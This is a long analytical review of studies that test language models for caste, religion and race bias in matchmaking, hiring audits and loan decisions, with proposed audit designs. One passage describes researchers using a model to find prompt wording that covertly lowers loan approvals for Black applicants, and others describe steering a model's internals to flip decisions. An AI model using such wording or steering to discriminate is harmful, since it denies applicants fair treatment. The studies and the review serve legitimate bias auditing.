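The penalty also applies to the Brahmin woman, who loses nearly four points from a Dalit man's viewpoint. The gap between the women almost disappears when averaged over all five viewpoints. GPT-5-nano was mostly predicting that traditional families want a match from their own caste, which is largely true. A 2012 survey cited by Naik and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of Indian marriages were between people of different castes.

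A hiring model has no reason to match applicants to an employer's caste, so the relevant result for hiring is any penalty that remains regardless of who is judging. Some models showed such a penalty on social acceptance: Llama 4 rated Dalits about 1.1 points below the average candidate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated Dalit women 0.6 points and Dalit men 1.0 points below average. Even this penalty depended on the question, since Llama 4 rated Dalits slightly above average on marital stability.

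The wedding stories by GPT-4 Turbo also suggest that the question matters. Seth and colleagues found that marriages between the General, OBC and SC categories were far more common in the stories than in reality. The rates were roughly what one would expect if the model picked each partner's caste independently:

share of mixed marriages = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the population share of category i. With shares of 30, 50 and 20 percent, picking each spouse's category independently would make 62 percent of marriages mixed. Models asked for a story thus wrote marriages that largely ignored caste boundaries, while models asked to rate a match gave ratings that followed them closely. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

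The explicit label is a weaker explanation. A label ensures the model recognises the caste, but most models in the Chilean study recognised the elite surnames too, several of them very clearly. In *DECASTE*, GPT-4o scored almost the same with surnames as with stated castes, although the tasks differed. Labels also tend to make models more cautious, which should have reduced the effect in matchmaking.

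A lack of other evidence probably contributes. The matrimonial profiles listed education, profession, income, age and height, but none of these determines whether a traditional family would approve. The Chilean profiles contained exactly the information needed for the score. However, clear evidence does not always prevent a stereotypical answer. In one example from Vedula and colleagues, the text made clear which of two people had trouble remembering things, but Llama-3.1-8B still chose the stereotypical answer when one had wrinkles and the other had smooth skin.

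Naik and colleagues also told two models to ignore caste labels and refuse biased viewpoints. In Llama 4, the gap between same-caste and mixed-caste matches shrank by about a third, from 1.61 to 1.08 points when the model took a man's viewpoint. In BharatGPT, a small model built for Indian languages, the gap did not change. Because they still prompted the models to answer as someone from a traditional family, this test cannot separate a model's own leaning from its imitation of such a person.

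An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving the same model eight versions of a task: hiring or matchmaking, with a surname or a stated caste, and with or without decisive evidence. If caste mattered in every matchmaking version and in none of the hiring versions, the cause would be the question the model was asked.

### What a stereotype score says about hiring

A high stereotype score does not prove that a model treats applicants unequally, as the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 show, and a low score does not rule it out. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations in the Chilean study but the largest, though still small, decision effect in favour of the elite. A test can also measure the wrong stereotype. Questions about cleanliness and cleverness would not detect a model that marks down SC graduates because it associates them with being admitted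 to college with lower marks. The same caution applies to stereotypes about Chinese provinces.

Stereotype tests are still useful for planning an audit because they cost little to run and show which groups and traits to examine more closely. If a model links Brahmins with intellect and Dalits with manual labour, an auditor should include jobs in which recruiters care about intellect, and then measure the scores the model gives applicants.

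Many researchers would object that this treats a stereotype as harmless until it keeps someone from getting a job. Seth and colleagues draw on the scholar Kate Crawford's list of harms, which includes demeaning a group, failing to recognise that it exists and leaving it out. None of these requires a decision. If a Dalit student asks a chatbot for stories about Indian weddings and keeps getting General-caste families, the student loses no interview but learns that General-caste weddings count as normal. ChatGPT changed Dhiraj Singha's surname to Sharma in a cover letter, which was an insult regardless of how the university replied.

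Abdullah X rightly accepts the objection that an association can do harm in the text a model writes even if it never affects a score. Such text may also influence decisions people make later. Naik and colleagues worry that families could treat a model's low rating of a Dalit match as neutral confirmation of their own prejudice. A hiring audit would detect neither harm, because it records only the scores applicants receive.

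## Caste in hiring audits of language models

Three audits have tested whether a caste surname changes how a language model treats a job applicant, and their results conflict. One found that two older OpenAI models strongly preferred applicants whose surnames were not associated with Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. The other two tested newer models and found no significant difference. The audits also used different names, materials and response formats, so the newer results do not show that the bias has disappeared.

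### Choosing three of twelve résumés

Zaveri and Shah (2025) report the large gap in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*. They prepared 48 engineering résumés, 90 first names and 270 surnames. Of the surnames, 90 were Scheduled Caste (SC), 90 were Scheduled Tribe (ST) and 90 were from everyone else. In each round, they drew 12 résumés at random and gave four SC surnames, four ST surnames and four other surnames. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then had to choose three of the twelve for an engineering role "with open ended requirements". The researchers repeated this 1,000 times.

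Eight of the twelve applicants had SC or ST surnames, so equal treatment would give them two thirds of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 16 percent and GPT-4 gave them 36 percent. The gap is easier to compare with other results as one applicant's chance of selection:

chance = 3 × (group's share of places) / (number of applicants in the group)

| Model | Other surname | SC or ST surname | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
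| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 13.5% | 3.6 |
| Equal treatment | 25% | 25% | 1 |

The largest caste ratio in the Indian field experiments was 1.9, so both models look far more biased than human employers. Chance cannot explain the models' results, because over 1,000 lists, random picks would rarely put the SC and ST share more than two percentage points from two thirds.

The order of the résumés might explain the caste gap, however. The paper's main text describes drawing résumés and names at random, but does not mention shuffling the twelve applicants before showing them to the model. If the four other surnames always came first, a model that favours early applicants would produce a caste gap without reacting to caste. ChatGPT seems to be such a model. In an experiment with 2,000 simulated applications, which Rao and colleagues cite, Puutio and Lin (2025) found that it favoured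 the first résumé it saw.

Half of the SC and ST surnames were tribal, and many tribal names are rare in English text and point to a particular region. Boro, one of the paper's examples, suggests Assam in the far north-east. The comparison group had no equally rare upper-caste names, so part of the gap could be a reaction to unfamiliar names. The "other" group also includes OBCs. If the models marked down OBC surnames too, the gap between SC and upper-caste applicants would be larger than the reported gap.

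The task also magnifies small preferences, because the résumés had similar qualifications, the prompt gave almost no criteria, and the model had to pick exactly three. Suppose the model's internal scores for the résumés follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 100, and the model picks the top three. A penalty of about 4 points for SC and ST surnames would then produce GPT-3.5's choices, and about 2 points would produce GPT-4's. An audit that asked for scores would report a much less dramatic result, even though the applicants would lose just as many interviews.

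### What showing past hires did

In a second part of the experiment, Zaveri and Shah showed the model three résumés of people the firm had supposedly hired, one from each of the three caste groups, and told it to use them as a guide. The SC and ST share of places rose from 16 to 57 percent with GPT-3.5 and from 36 to 63 percent with GPT-4, close to the two thirds that equal treatment would give.

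The researchers call this training, but the examples were only extra text in the prompt and did not change the models themselves. The examples may have helped by giving the model something other than names to compare, such as skills. The model may instead have copied the caste mix of the past hires, two of whom had SC or ST surnames. If so, the many employers that have mostly hired upper-caste engineers would make the bias worse by showing the model their real past hires. Repeating the test with nameless past hires, or with three upper-caste ones, would show which explanation is right.

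The improvement is also weak evidence that list order did not cause the original gap. The researchers built the lists of twelve in the same way both times, and a model that chose applicants because they came early in the list would probably have continued to do so. But changing the prompt can change how a model responds to order, so only shuffled lists would show whether order caused the gap.

### Invented names and occupations

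Zaveri and Shah also ran four studies of associations. In one, they asked both models to invent 50 names for people in each of 128 occupational groups. In every broad division of the labour market, at most 4 percent of the surnames were SC and at most 1 percent were ST. SC people make up 17.9 percent of India's workforce, and ST people make up 15.8 percent.

The comparison overstates the shortfall. The researchers used the caste-census table to give each surname the category most of its bearers reported. A list of 50 people called Kumar would therefore count as having no SC members, although about 12 percent of Kumars in Bihar are SC. A fairer estimate would add up the shares:

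expected SC share = (1/N) × Σ (SC share of surname i)

With this formula, the 50 Kumars would count as 12 percent SC. The models probably did underrepresent SC and ST people, but by less than the published figures.

Zaveri and Shah tried two remedies. When they asked for names from a particular district, the SC and ST shares rose to 12.6 and 11.3 percent for GPT-4, and to 10.3 and 8.6 percent for GPT-3.5. However, these shares were nearly the same for every district, while the real shares vary widely across India. Asking the models to include General, OBC, SC and ST names also helped, but the SC and ST names then appeared more often in occupations that require less schooling.

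The researchers also reversed the task by giving the models a name and asking for a background, a job and an income. They combined 150 surnames with the first names Aman and Sapna, which people from many communities use. GPT-3.5 assigned 98 percent of the Scheduled Tribe (ST) names jobs requiring at most 13 years of education, and every one of them an income below 50,000 rupees a month. It assigned 74 percent of the other surnames jobs requiring more than 13 years, and 48 percent of them an income above 50,000 rupees. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

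The pattern was similar with the real names of 6,077 alumni of a leading Indian business school, all of whom had at least 17 years of education. This result shows that both models distinguished many SC and ST surnames from others, which makes it more plausible that surnames affected their output in the shortlisting task. The models were given only the names, so the result does not show how they would assess an applicant whose résumé listed the degree.

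Roy and colleagues asked four newer models to invent names for different occupations, and SC and ST names were again scarce:

| Source | SC and ST share |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% |
| Indian population, 2011 caste census | 29.4% |

The same four models showed no significant caste gap when they scored résumés, even though their caste associations were skewed. The result for elite surnames in Chile was similar.

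### Swapping names on interview transcripts

In the audit by Rao and colleagues, GPT-4o rated each of 50 Indian interview transcripts under eight names. It rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5, including one about whether a recruiter would be willing to hire the applicant. The researchers averaged these ratings into four measures: hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

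The p-values for caste and region were above 0.10 on every measure. The p-values for gender were 0.031 for hireability and 0.034 for positive impression, but a follow-up comparison did not confirm these differences. With three attributes tested on four measures, one or two p-values this low are not surprising.

The paper gives no estimate of the caste gap or its uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how small a gap the audit could have found. If GPT-4o's ratings of one transcript typically varied by 0.3 points between versions, comparing 200 upper-caste with 200 lower-caste versions would give a standard error of

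0.3 × √(2/200) = 0.03 points

and a detection floor of about 0.08 points, before allowing for differences between names. An audit of this size may therefore have been fairly sensitive, provided that GPT-4o recognised the names.

The main doubt is whether the model recognized caste from the names. Rao and colleagues replaced universities and cities with placeholders, so the name was almost the only clue. They did not report checking whether the model linked the names to caste, and they acknowledge that it may have missed the cue. Their scoring prompt also told the model not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. The result is most relevant to employers who include the same instruction, because a model may behave differently without it.

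### Why the Indian transcripts scored below British ones

Before swapping names, Rao and colleagues compared anonymised transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. They recruited 100 people in each group, and after technical problems, 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts remained. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 both gave the Indian transcripts lower ratings. On most measures, the typical Indian rating was between 2 and 2.75, and the typical British rating was between 2.75 and 3.25.

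The researchers tested the difference with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every Indian transcript with every British one. Dividing its statistic, U, by the number of pairs gives the chance that a randomly chosen Indian transcript scored higher, with ties counted as half. For GPT-4o's hireability ratings, this is

2,284.5 / (99 × 95) = 24%

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
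| Hireability | 24% | 20% |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% |

No difference would give 50 percent. Only Gemini's result for self-promotion could plausibly be chance.

Rao and colleagues then tested whether the applicants' language explained the gap. In a regression that controlled for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and hedging or assertive words, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

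They also concluded that the models penalised long sentences, which might hurt speakers of formal Indian English. Their own figures do not support this. Each extra word per sentence lowered the hireability score by 0.014 points in the regression, and each extra point on the reading-ease scale lowered it by 0.016. But longer sentences also reduce reading ease, by 1.015 points per word. For words of the same length, the net effect of one more word per sentence is therefore

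−0.014 + (0.016 × 1.015) = +0.002 points

This is practically zero, and the other three measures give the same result. The models seem instead to have given higher scores for longer words. An extra 0.1 syllables per word would raise the hireability score by about 0.14 points.

The remaining gap is weak evidence of bias against Indian applicants, because the two groups were not comparable. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university. The British group came from an online recruitment platform, half of them were 30 or older, and all spoke English as a first language. The interviews included questions about work experience and leadership, which older applicants have more to say about. Automatic transcription may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a check of 30 percent of the transcripts found that most errors were in names, which the researchers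 had removed. No human recruiters rated the transcripts, so the British answers may have been better.

### What a name swap misses

Even so, the comparison is a reminder that a name swap can detect only a reaction to the name. Real applicants from different groups may also differ in how they speak, where they studied and what they do in their spare time:

total gap = effect of the name + effect of everything else that differs

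Suppose SC applicants in some region more often attended schools that taught in the local language, and a model takes 0.3 points off for their English. They would lose those points under any surname, so a name swap would find no gap. Removing names from applications would not help them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* makes the same point about Singapore, where languages, hobbies and volunteering can reveal an applicant's group on an anonymised résumé.

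Whether such a penalty is unfair depends on the job. Fluent English matters in a call centre but much less in a warehouse. To measure the penalty by caste, an auditor would need interviews with SC and upper-caste applicants of similar age and training, rated by both the model and recruiters who know what the job requires. If the gap between the two groups were larger in the model's ratings than in the recruiters', the model would be adding a penalty of its own, although the recruiters might be biased too.

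### SC and ST surnames in four open-weight models

In the most recent of the three audits, Roy and colleagues had four open-weight models score 80 named versions of each résumé. Using an SC/ST surname instead of a control surname had no significant effect on the scores or on whether the models shortlisted the applicant.

As with the interview audit, the paper reports neither the size of the average gap nor a confidence interval. A companion test gives some idea of what the method can detect. It used résumés for the same jobs, with first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models showed none. On one résumé for an orthopaedic surgeon, Nemotron's median score was 78 for Hispanic men's names and 85 for South Asian women's. The method can detect a name effect of about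 this size in at least some cases, but it might still miss a caste gap of one or two points.

The surname groups are a more serious weakness. The paper presents Nadar as an SC/ST surname and Yadav as "Reserved-associated", a label it contrasts with "Other". But the government's *Central List of OBCs for the State of Tamilnadu* includes both communities, with Nadar (including Christian Nadars) as entry 104 and Yadava as entry 168. "Ahir, Yadav" is also the first entry in the National Commission for Backward Classes' *Central List of OBCs for the State of Uttar Pradesh*. These lists classify communities rather than surnames, so a person named Nadar or Yadav could belong to another category, but neither name is a good signal of SC or ST status.

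Mistakes like this shrink the measured gap. If a quarter of the SC/ST surnames were really OBC names, and a model took 4 points off SC and ST applicants but none off OBC applicants, the audit would find a gap of only 3 points. The two examples do not show how common the problem is in the full list.

A surname's category can also depend on the state. Zaveri and Shah give Valmiki as a typical SC surname, and it is strongly associated with sanitation work in northern India. But Tamil Nadu lists Valmiki among the OBCs. An auditor should check each surname against the SC, ST and OBC lists for the state that the résumé suggests.

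### Why three striking pairs prove little

In the three pairs of names that Roy and colleagues picked out, both applicants got the same score on the complete résumé. The gaps appeared only after the researchers had removed required qualifications:

| Pair | Model | Complete résumé | Weakened résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooja Nadar, Pooja Duraisamy | GPT-OSS-120B | 85, 85 | 55, 78 |
| Rahul Damor, Rahul Tiwari | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72, 72 | 30, 70 |
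| Sneha Yadav, Sneha Jha | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 88, 88 | 78, 55 |

Random variation is the simpler of two explanations for the 23-point Nadar and Yadav gaps, because the researchers looked for large gaps after seeing the scores. Suppose an auditor compares 40 pairs of names on one résumé for each of 14 jobs, with four models, making 2,240 pairs in total. If the scores vary randomly by 5 points and names have no effect, the largest gap will typically be about 25 points. The other explanation is that a model could treat surnames equally on a strong résumé but use them to decide a doubtful case, which would be worrying.

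The 40-point gap between Damor and Tiwari is too large for this simple picture to explain, but scores do not always vary smoothly. A model may deduct points for a missing qualification in one run and not in another. For the backend engineering job, removing evidence of database skills lowered an applicant's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, and removing experience with REST interfaces, a common way for programs to exchange data, lowered it by about 11. If a résumé lacked both, its score would fall from 85 to about 54 if the model deducted points for both, and to about 74 if it deducted points only for the missing REST experience. This could produce a difference like the one between Nadar and Duraisamy even if the names had no effect.

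The direction of the gaps does not suggest caste bias either. Sneha Yadav scored higher than Sneha Jha, whose surname is Brahmin. A fair follow-up would treat such pairs as predictions and test them on new data. An auditor could send the six weakened résumés to the models 100 times each, then add other Tamil, tribal and Brahmin surnames. If Damor still scored 40 points below Tiwari on average, the gap would be real for those two names, and the other surnames would show whether it extended to their groups.

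### Other recent work on caste and hiring

Two other projects deal with caste at work but do not measure who gets selected. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate for a schoolteacher or software developer job. The Indian profiles stated whether the candidate was Brahmin or Dalit, and most also mentioned a disability. The researchers counted several kinds of harmful comment, such as valuing someone mainly as a token of diversity or calling them inspiring because of their disability. Some kinds became 10 to 51 percent more common when disabled candidates also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

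This shows how models may describe Dalit candidates, but not whether they would reject them. A model that praises a Dalit applicant for adding diversity could be more likely to recommend them. The study also focuses on disability, so it provides little evidence about Dalit applicants in general.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate published an informal test of Grok, Gemini and Claude in July 2026. None of the three gave a Dalit surname when asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office. When Gemini polished an e-mail from "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", it deleted the word Dalit but kept the surname. Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it in another, while Grok was more likely to keep it. These are single examples, but they matter for audits that state caste explicitly, because if applicants write their résumés with such tools, the label may be gone before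 any screening model reads them.

### Why the three audits disagree

| | Zaveri and Shah | Rao and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Four open-weight models |
| Material | 48 engineering résumés | 50 interview transcripts | Résumés for 14 jobs |
| Names | 270 surnames | 60 full names | 80 named versions per résumé |
| Compared groups | SC and ST with everyone else | Lower with upper caste | SC/ST with control surnames |
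| Response format | Choose 3 of 12 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| Result | SC and ST got 16% and 36% of places instead of 67% | No significant gap | No significant gap |

The age of the models is the most obvious explanation. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, GPT-4 had a smaller one, and the newer models had no significant gap. OpenAI has replaced both older models several times, and even GPT-4o is now old. The American audit by Gao and colleagues shows a similar change, since GPT-3.5 was the only one of their 14 models that significantly favoured white names.

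But this explanation alone does not account for the size of the caste gap. In the American audit, GPT-3.5 accepted applicants with white and Black names at almost the same rate. In the Indian one, it chose other surnames more than ten times as often as SC and ST surnames. The model may be much more biased about caste than about race, but the tasks also differed greatly. The American audit left little room for a preference to show because the model accepted nine applicants in ten, whereas the Indian audit required it to reject nine in twelve.

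The response format could therefore explain why the results differ. In the example above, a penalty of only 2 points was enough to produce GPT-4's lopsided shortlists. An audit with 40 surnames per group and 14 jobs could easily miss a penalty of that size. Its detection floor is also about 2 points if surnames and caste gaps each vary by 2 points and repeated answers by 3, as in the earlier examples. The newer models may not have such a penalty, but finding no significant gaps in scores does not rule out a large gap in shortlists.

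The prompts also differed in how much detail they gave the models. Zaveri and Shah described the role only vaguely, whereas Roy and colleagues supplied a job description with required qualifications, and Rao and colleagues supplied detailed rating scales. A surname should influence a model's output less when the relevant evidence is clear. A lack of decisive evidence may also have contributed to the large caste effects in the matchmaking audit by Naik and colleagues.

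Differences between the surname lists probably contributed. Zaveri and Shah's other studies suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 distinguished many of the SC and ST surnames. There is no such evidence for the other two audits. Of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested, only the DeepSeek model is closely related to one used in the direct tests of caste recognition. That related model, DeepSeek-V4, identified just a third of the SC names from Rajasthan.

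The forced choice and the vague job description seem the most likely reasons for the size of the gap Zaveri and Shah found, and unshuffled lists may have added to it. It is unknown whether a current model would do better on the same task. Audits in which models scored applicants are weak evidence that a model will be fair when an employer asks it to pick the best three of twelve.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

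The way to find out is to vary the models, formats, surnames and job descriptions in one experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran did part of this for American names by using the same applications for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. A caste version could work as follows:

1. Take 48 résumés of varied quality and the surname lists from all three audits, with the miscoded names corrected. Add rare upper-caste surnames as a control.
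2. Ask each model which caste each name suggests, in separate conversations.
3. Have each model score every résumé under 80 names from each list, once with a vague role and once with a full job description.
4. Have the same model choose three of twelve applicants, in 1,000 shuffled lists for each combination of surname list and job description.
5. Build a second shortlist for each of those lists by taking the three applicants with the highest scores from step 3.

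The last step tests whether the forced choice creates the bias or only magnifies it. If shortlists built from the scores favour upper-caste surnames as strongly as the model's own choices do, the forced choice only magnifies a penalty already in the scores. If only the model's own choices favour those surnames, the bias comes from comparing applicants side by side.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
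|---|---|
| Age of the model | Older models show a gap in every format, and newer ones in none |
| Forced choice | Old and new models show large gaps in shortlists and small ones in scores |
| List order | The large gap disappears when the lists are shuffled |
| Vague job description | The gap shrinks when the prompt lists the required qualifications |
| Surname lists | The gap is largest for names that the model identifies as SC or ST |
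| Rare names | Rare upper-caste surnames lose as many points as SC and ST surnames |
| Low statistical power | A small gap appears in the scores of all models once the estimates are precise enough |

Scoring would take 48 × 80 × 3 × 2 = 23,040 requests per model, and the shortlists another 6,000. Bone and colleagues sent four times as many to each model in their American audit, so the cost is manageable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may no longer be available. Without them, the experiment can still show whether current models have a caste gap in shortlists, but not whether the gap in the older models came from the models or from the task.

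## Lending decisions and advice on pay

A lender decides whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, what interest rate to charge, and how much collateral to require (property the lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay). A model could penalise a surname in one of these decisions but not in another. No published audit appears to have tested any of these decisions with matched Indian applications that differ only in caste or religion. The closest evidence concerns Indian loan officers, American mortgage applicants, and Indians who ask a model for advice about pay.

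### How a credit audit differs from a hiring audit

Loan approvals and interest rates can show opposite biases. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) wrote prompts that stated a male loan applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score. They asked for a yes-or-no decision in one task and an interest rate in another. A small Mistral model offered Black men with low scores higher interest rates than white men with the same scores, but its confidence in approving them was also higher. Testing only approvals would have shown a bias in favour of Black applicants.

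Interest rates are also misleading if the auditor averages only the loans that the model approves. In this invented example, the model penalises Paswan on every file:

| Credit score | Rate for Jha | Rate for Paswan |
|---|---|---|
| 690 | 14% | Refused |
| 720 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 760 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Average of the offers | 12% | 11.5% |

Paswan seems to pay less because the refusal removed his most expensive loan from the average. The auditor can avoid this by asking for a rate on every file, including those the model would refuse, and reporting refusals separately.

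Credit files consist mostly of numbers, and when the numbers are very good or very bad, a name is unlikely to change the decision. Suppose a model approves Jha from a credit score of 680 and Paswan only from 695. The approval gap depends on which files the auditor tests:

| Scores in the test files | Approval gap |
|---|---|
| All above 750 | 0 points |
| Spread evenly from 300 to 900 | 2.5 points |
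| Spread evenly from 660 to 720 | 25 points |

Paswan needs a credit score 15 points higher than Jha's in all three rows, so the auditor should report that penalty directly. American results also suggest testing borderline files. Cook and Kazinnik found the largest differences in interest rates at credit scores below 600 and little difference above 650. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) used real loan files in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* and found that several generations of models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates, with larger gaps on riskier loans.

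A loan file also gives a full address, which can reveal caste. Many Indian villages and towns have separate Dalit neighbourhoods, and a colony named after Ambedkar often suggests one. An auditor can separate the effect of the address from that of the surname by pairing each surname with each of two addresses. An address penalty is harder to interpret than a surname penalty, however, because property values, and therefore the value of the collateral, differ between neighbourhoods.

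### How Indian loan officers treated their own group

The best human comparison comes from a large state-owned Indian bank. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016) analysed the bank's records from 1999 to 2005, which cover 2.9 million borrowers and more than 2,000 branches. They sorted borrowers and branch heads into nine groups: five minority religions and, among Hindus, the General, OBC, SC and ST categories.

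The bank regularly moved its branch heads, who stayed for about two years on average, to reduce corruption and favouritism. When a Muslim officer replaced a Hindu one, the researchers could compare lending to Muslims at the same branch before and after. Their regression was

outcome = β × same group + group-in-branch effect + branch-in-quarter effect + group-in-district-and-quarter effect + noise

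Here "same group" is 1 if the branch head belongs to the borrowers' group and 0 otherwise. The other terms control for stable differences between groups at a branch, changes affecting the whole branch, and changes affecting a group across the district. Before a new branch head arrived, the groups' shares of lending showed no trend that could explain the later change.

Having an officer from a given group raised that group's share of the branch's new credit by 6.5 percentage points. Because that share averages 11.6 percent, the relative increase for a typical group was much larger than the 6.5 percent reported in the American Economic Association's *When bankers and borrowers come from the same culture, does everybody win?* (2017) and in the study's own introduction. The effect was about half as large when the researchers gave more weight to groups with more borrowers. It was larger for most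 religious minorities than for Hindu castes, among which it ranged from 1.2 points for Scheduled Caste borrowers to 3.3 for General ones.

Borrowers who shared the officer's group were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be over 60 days late a year later, compared with an average of 8.6 percent. They also posted about 4 rupees less collateral per 100 rupees of credit. Favouritism should have made their loans riskier, because officers would have accepted weaker borrowers from their own group. Fisman and colleagues conclude that a shared background probably helped officers to judge borrowers or enforce repayment. Headquarters set the interest rates, so officers had little chance to discriminate on price.

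Better information can still put minorities at a disadvantage. According to VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* (2018), a Christian borrower had a 0.45 percent chance of meeting a Christian branch head, while a General-caste Hindu had a more than 53 percent chance of meeting one from their own group.

A later study, *Experience of Communal Conflicts and Inter-group Lending* (Fisman, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), found that Hindu managers who had experienced religious riots lent relatively less to Muslims, and that their loans to Muslims were less likely to default. This is evidence of prejudice, because we would expect fewer defaults if those managers required Muslims to be safer borrowers than Hindus.

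Unlike a correspondence study, the bank study used real borrowers with their own names rather than randomly assigned ones, and the bank's transfers varied the officer's group, not the applicant's. The records cover only loans granted, not applications refused. New officers may also have led more people from their own group to apply, so the result combines the behaviour of borrowers and officers.

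These differences limit the comparison with a language model, which has no caste to share with an applicant and usually sees only the file, so the officers' 6.5 points are not a benchmark for an approval gap between two surnames. Without repayment data, the extra lending in the study would have looked like simple favouritism. A matched-pair audit has no such data, because its invented applicants never repay or default.

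### A mortgage audit that looked inside the model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested whether a model that makes equal decisions also represents the applicants the same way internally. They created 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one applicant had a typically white American name and the other a typically Black American name. They had Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, approve or deny each application.

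The model approved 27.27 percent of white names and 27.13 percent of Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions: 12 in which only the white name got approval and 10 in which only the Black name did. The gap is

(12 − 10) / 1,500 = 0.13 percentage points

with a p-value of 0.83. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.5 to +0.7 points.

Many applications had such low credit scores that the model would have denied them under any name, which could have hidden a gap. The researchers also compared the model's raw scores for "approve" and "deny", which can change even when the decision does not, and again found no significant difference. The result covers only approvals, so it does not rule out the gaps in interest rates that Bowen and colleagues found. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose models approved 56 percent of loan applications, also found no significant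 racial gap in lending.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's internal representations. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the numbers for the white name from those for the Black name and averaged the result over all pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

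To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's numbers while it processed an application:

changed numbers = original numbers + strength × average difference

They applied this to 32 approved applications with white names. At a strength of 40 in some middle layers, nearly all the approvals became denials. Pushing denied Black applicants towards the white average had little effect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the intervention worked best on applications with Black names, and in Llama 3.1 it mostly made the output incoherent.

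"Fair outputs, biased internals" therefore means that the model makes nearly equal decisions but still carries information about race that can change those decisions when someone amplifies it. "Biased" is a strong word for this, because any model that recognises which names are typically Black will represent the two groups differently, and the Chilean surname study showed that a model can recognise status without using it in a decision. Amplifying the information also has a far stronger effect on the model than a name does. In the middle layers, the racial difference is about 1 percent of the size of the model's internal values, so adding it 40 times changes them by about 40 percent.

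The researchers compared this with adding the differences between two white names or two Black names, which overturned far fewer approvals. But those differences were much smaller, so adding them at the same strength would affect the model less. Random changes of the same size as the racial difference would be a better control.

In a more practical test, Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that lowered approval for Black names without openly asking for racial discrimination. The most effective wording reduced approval to 10 percent for Black names, compared with 37.6 percent for white names. However, both that wording and the second most effective one told the model to consider the applicant's name. The other two did not mention names and produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. The result is still a warning for lenders, because an instruction to favour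 applicants who resemble past borrowers could look harmless.

Measuring an open-weight model's internal values could also help an auditor of caste bias. If these values differ no more between Jha and Paswan than between two Brahmin names, the model probably doesn't distinguish Jha from Paswan by caste. As with the signal check, a larger difference would not show that the model uses caste to decide.

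### A caste and religion audit of credit decisions

An audit of credit decisions could combine the name lists and checks from hiring audits with files close to the model's approval limit:

1. Write 40 Indian loan files with different incomes, debts, jobs and loan purposes, but no names. For each one, vary the credit score to find where the model starts to approve the loan.
2. Set the scores at several levels just below and above that limit, and include a few easy files to confirm that the model responds to risk.
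3. Put 40 SC and 40 upper-caste Hindu surnames from one state on every file. Add Muslim names, and report their gap with each Hindu group separately.
4. Give every applicant the same address in the main test. In a second test, combine the surnames with addresses in Dalit and mixed neighbourhoods of similar income and property values.
5. In separate conversations, ask for approval, the largest acceptable loan, the interest rate and the collateral.
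6. Check which caste and religion the model infers from each name, and include rare upper-caste surnames as a control.

The auditor should report how much higher an SC applicant's credit score must be for the same chance of approval, and the differences in loan amount, interest rate and collateral. Combining these into one bias score requires deciding, for example, how much extra interest is as bad as a refusal.

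A bank could also test the model on its own past loans, for which it knows who repaid. If SC borrowers whom the model rated as risky repaid more often than upper-caste borrowers with the same rating, the model would be overstating their risk. But banks have repayment records only for people who received loans, and past loan officers may have held SC applicants to a higher standard.

### What RupeeBias measured

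The largest Indian test of financial answers, *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), is about pay. It gave nine models 39,150 prompts from imaginary technology workers. The workers asked what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work. Half the prompts were in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online.

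Each prompt stated one of 87 identities, such as "I am a Dalit" or "I am Muslim", while the qualifications, job or service stayed the same. The identities included 24 castes and caste categories, 12 religious groups and 30 regional groups, and the rest concerned gender, disability and living in a city or village. Most people would not mention their caste when asking about a salary, and models may respond differently to a stated caste than to a surname.

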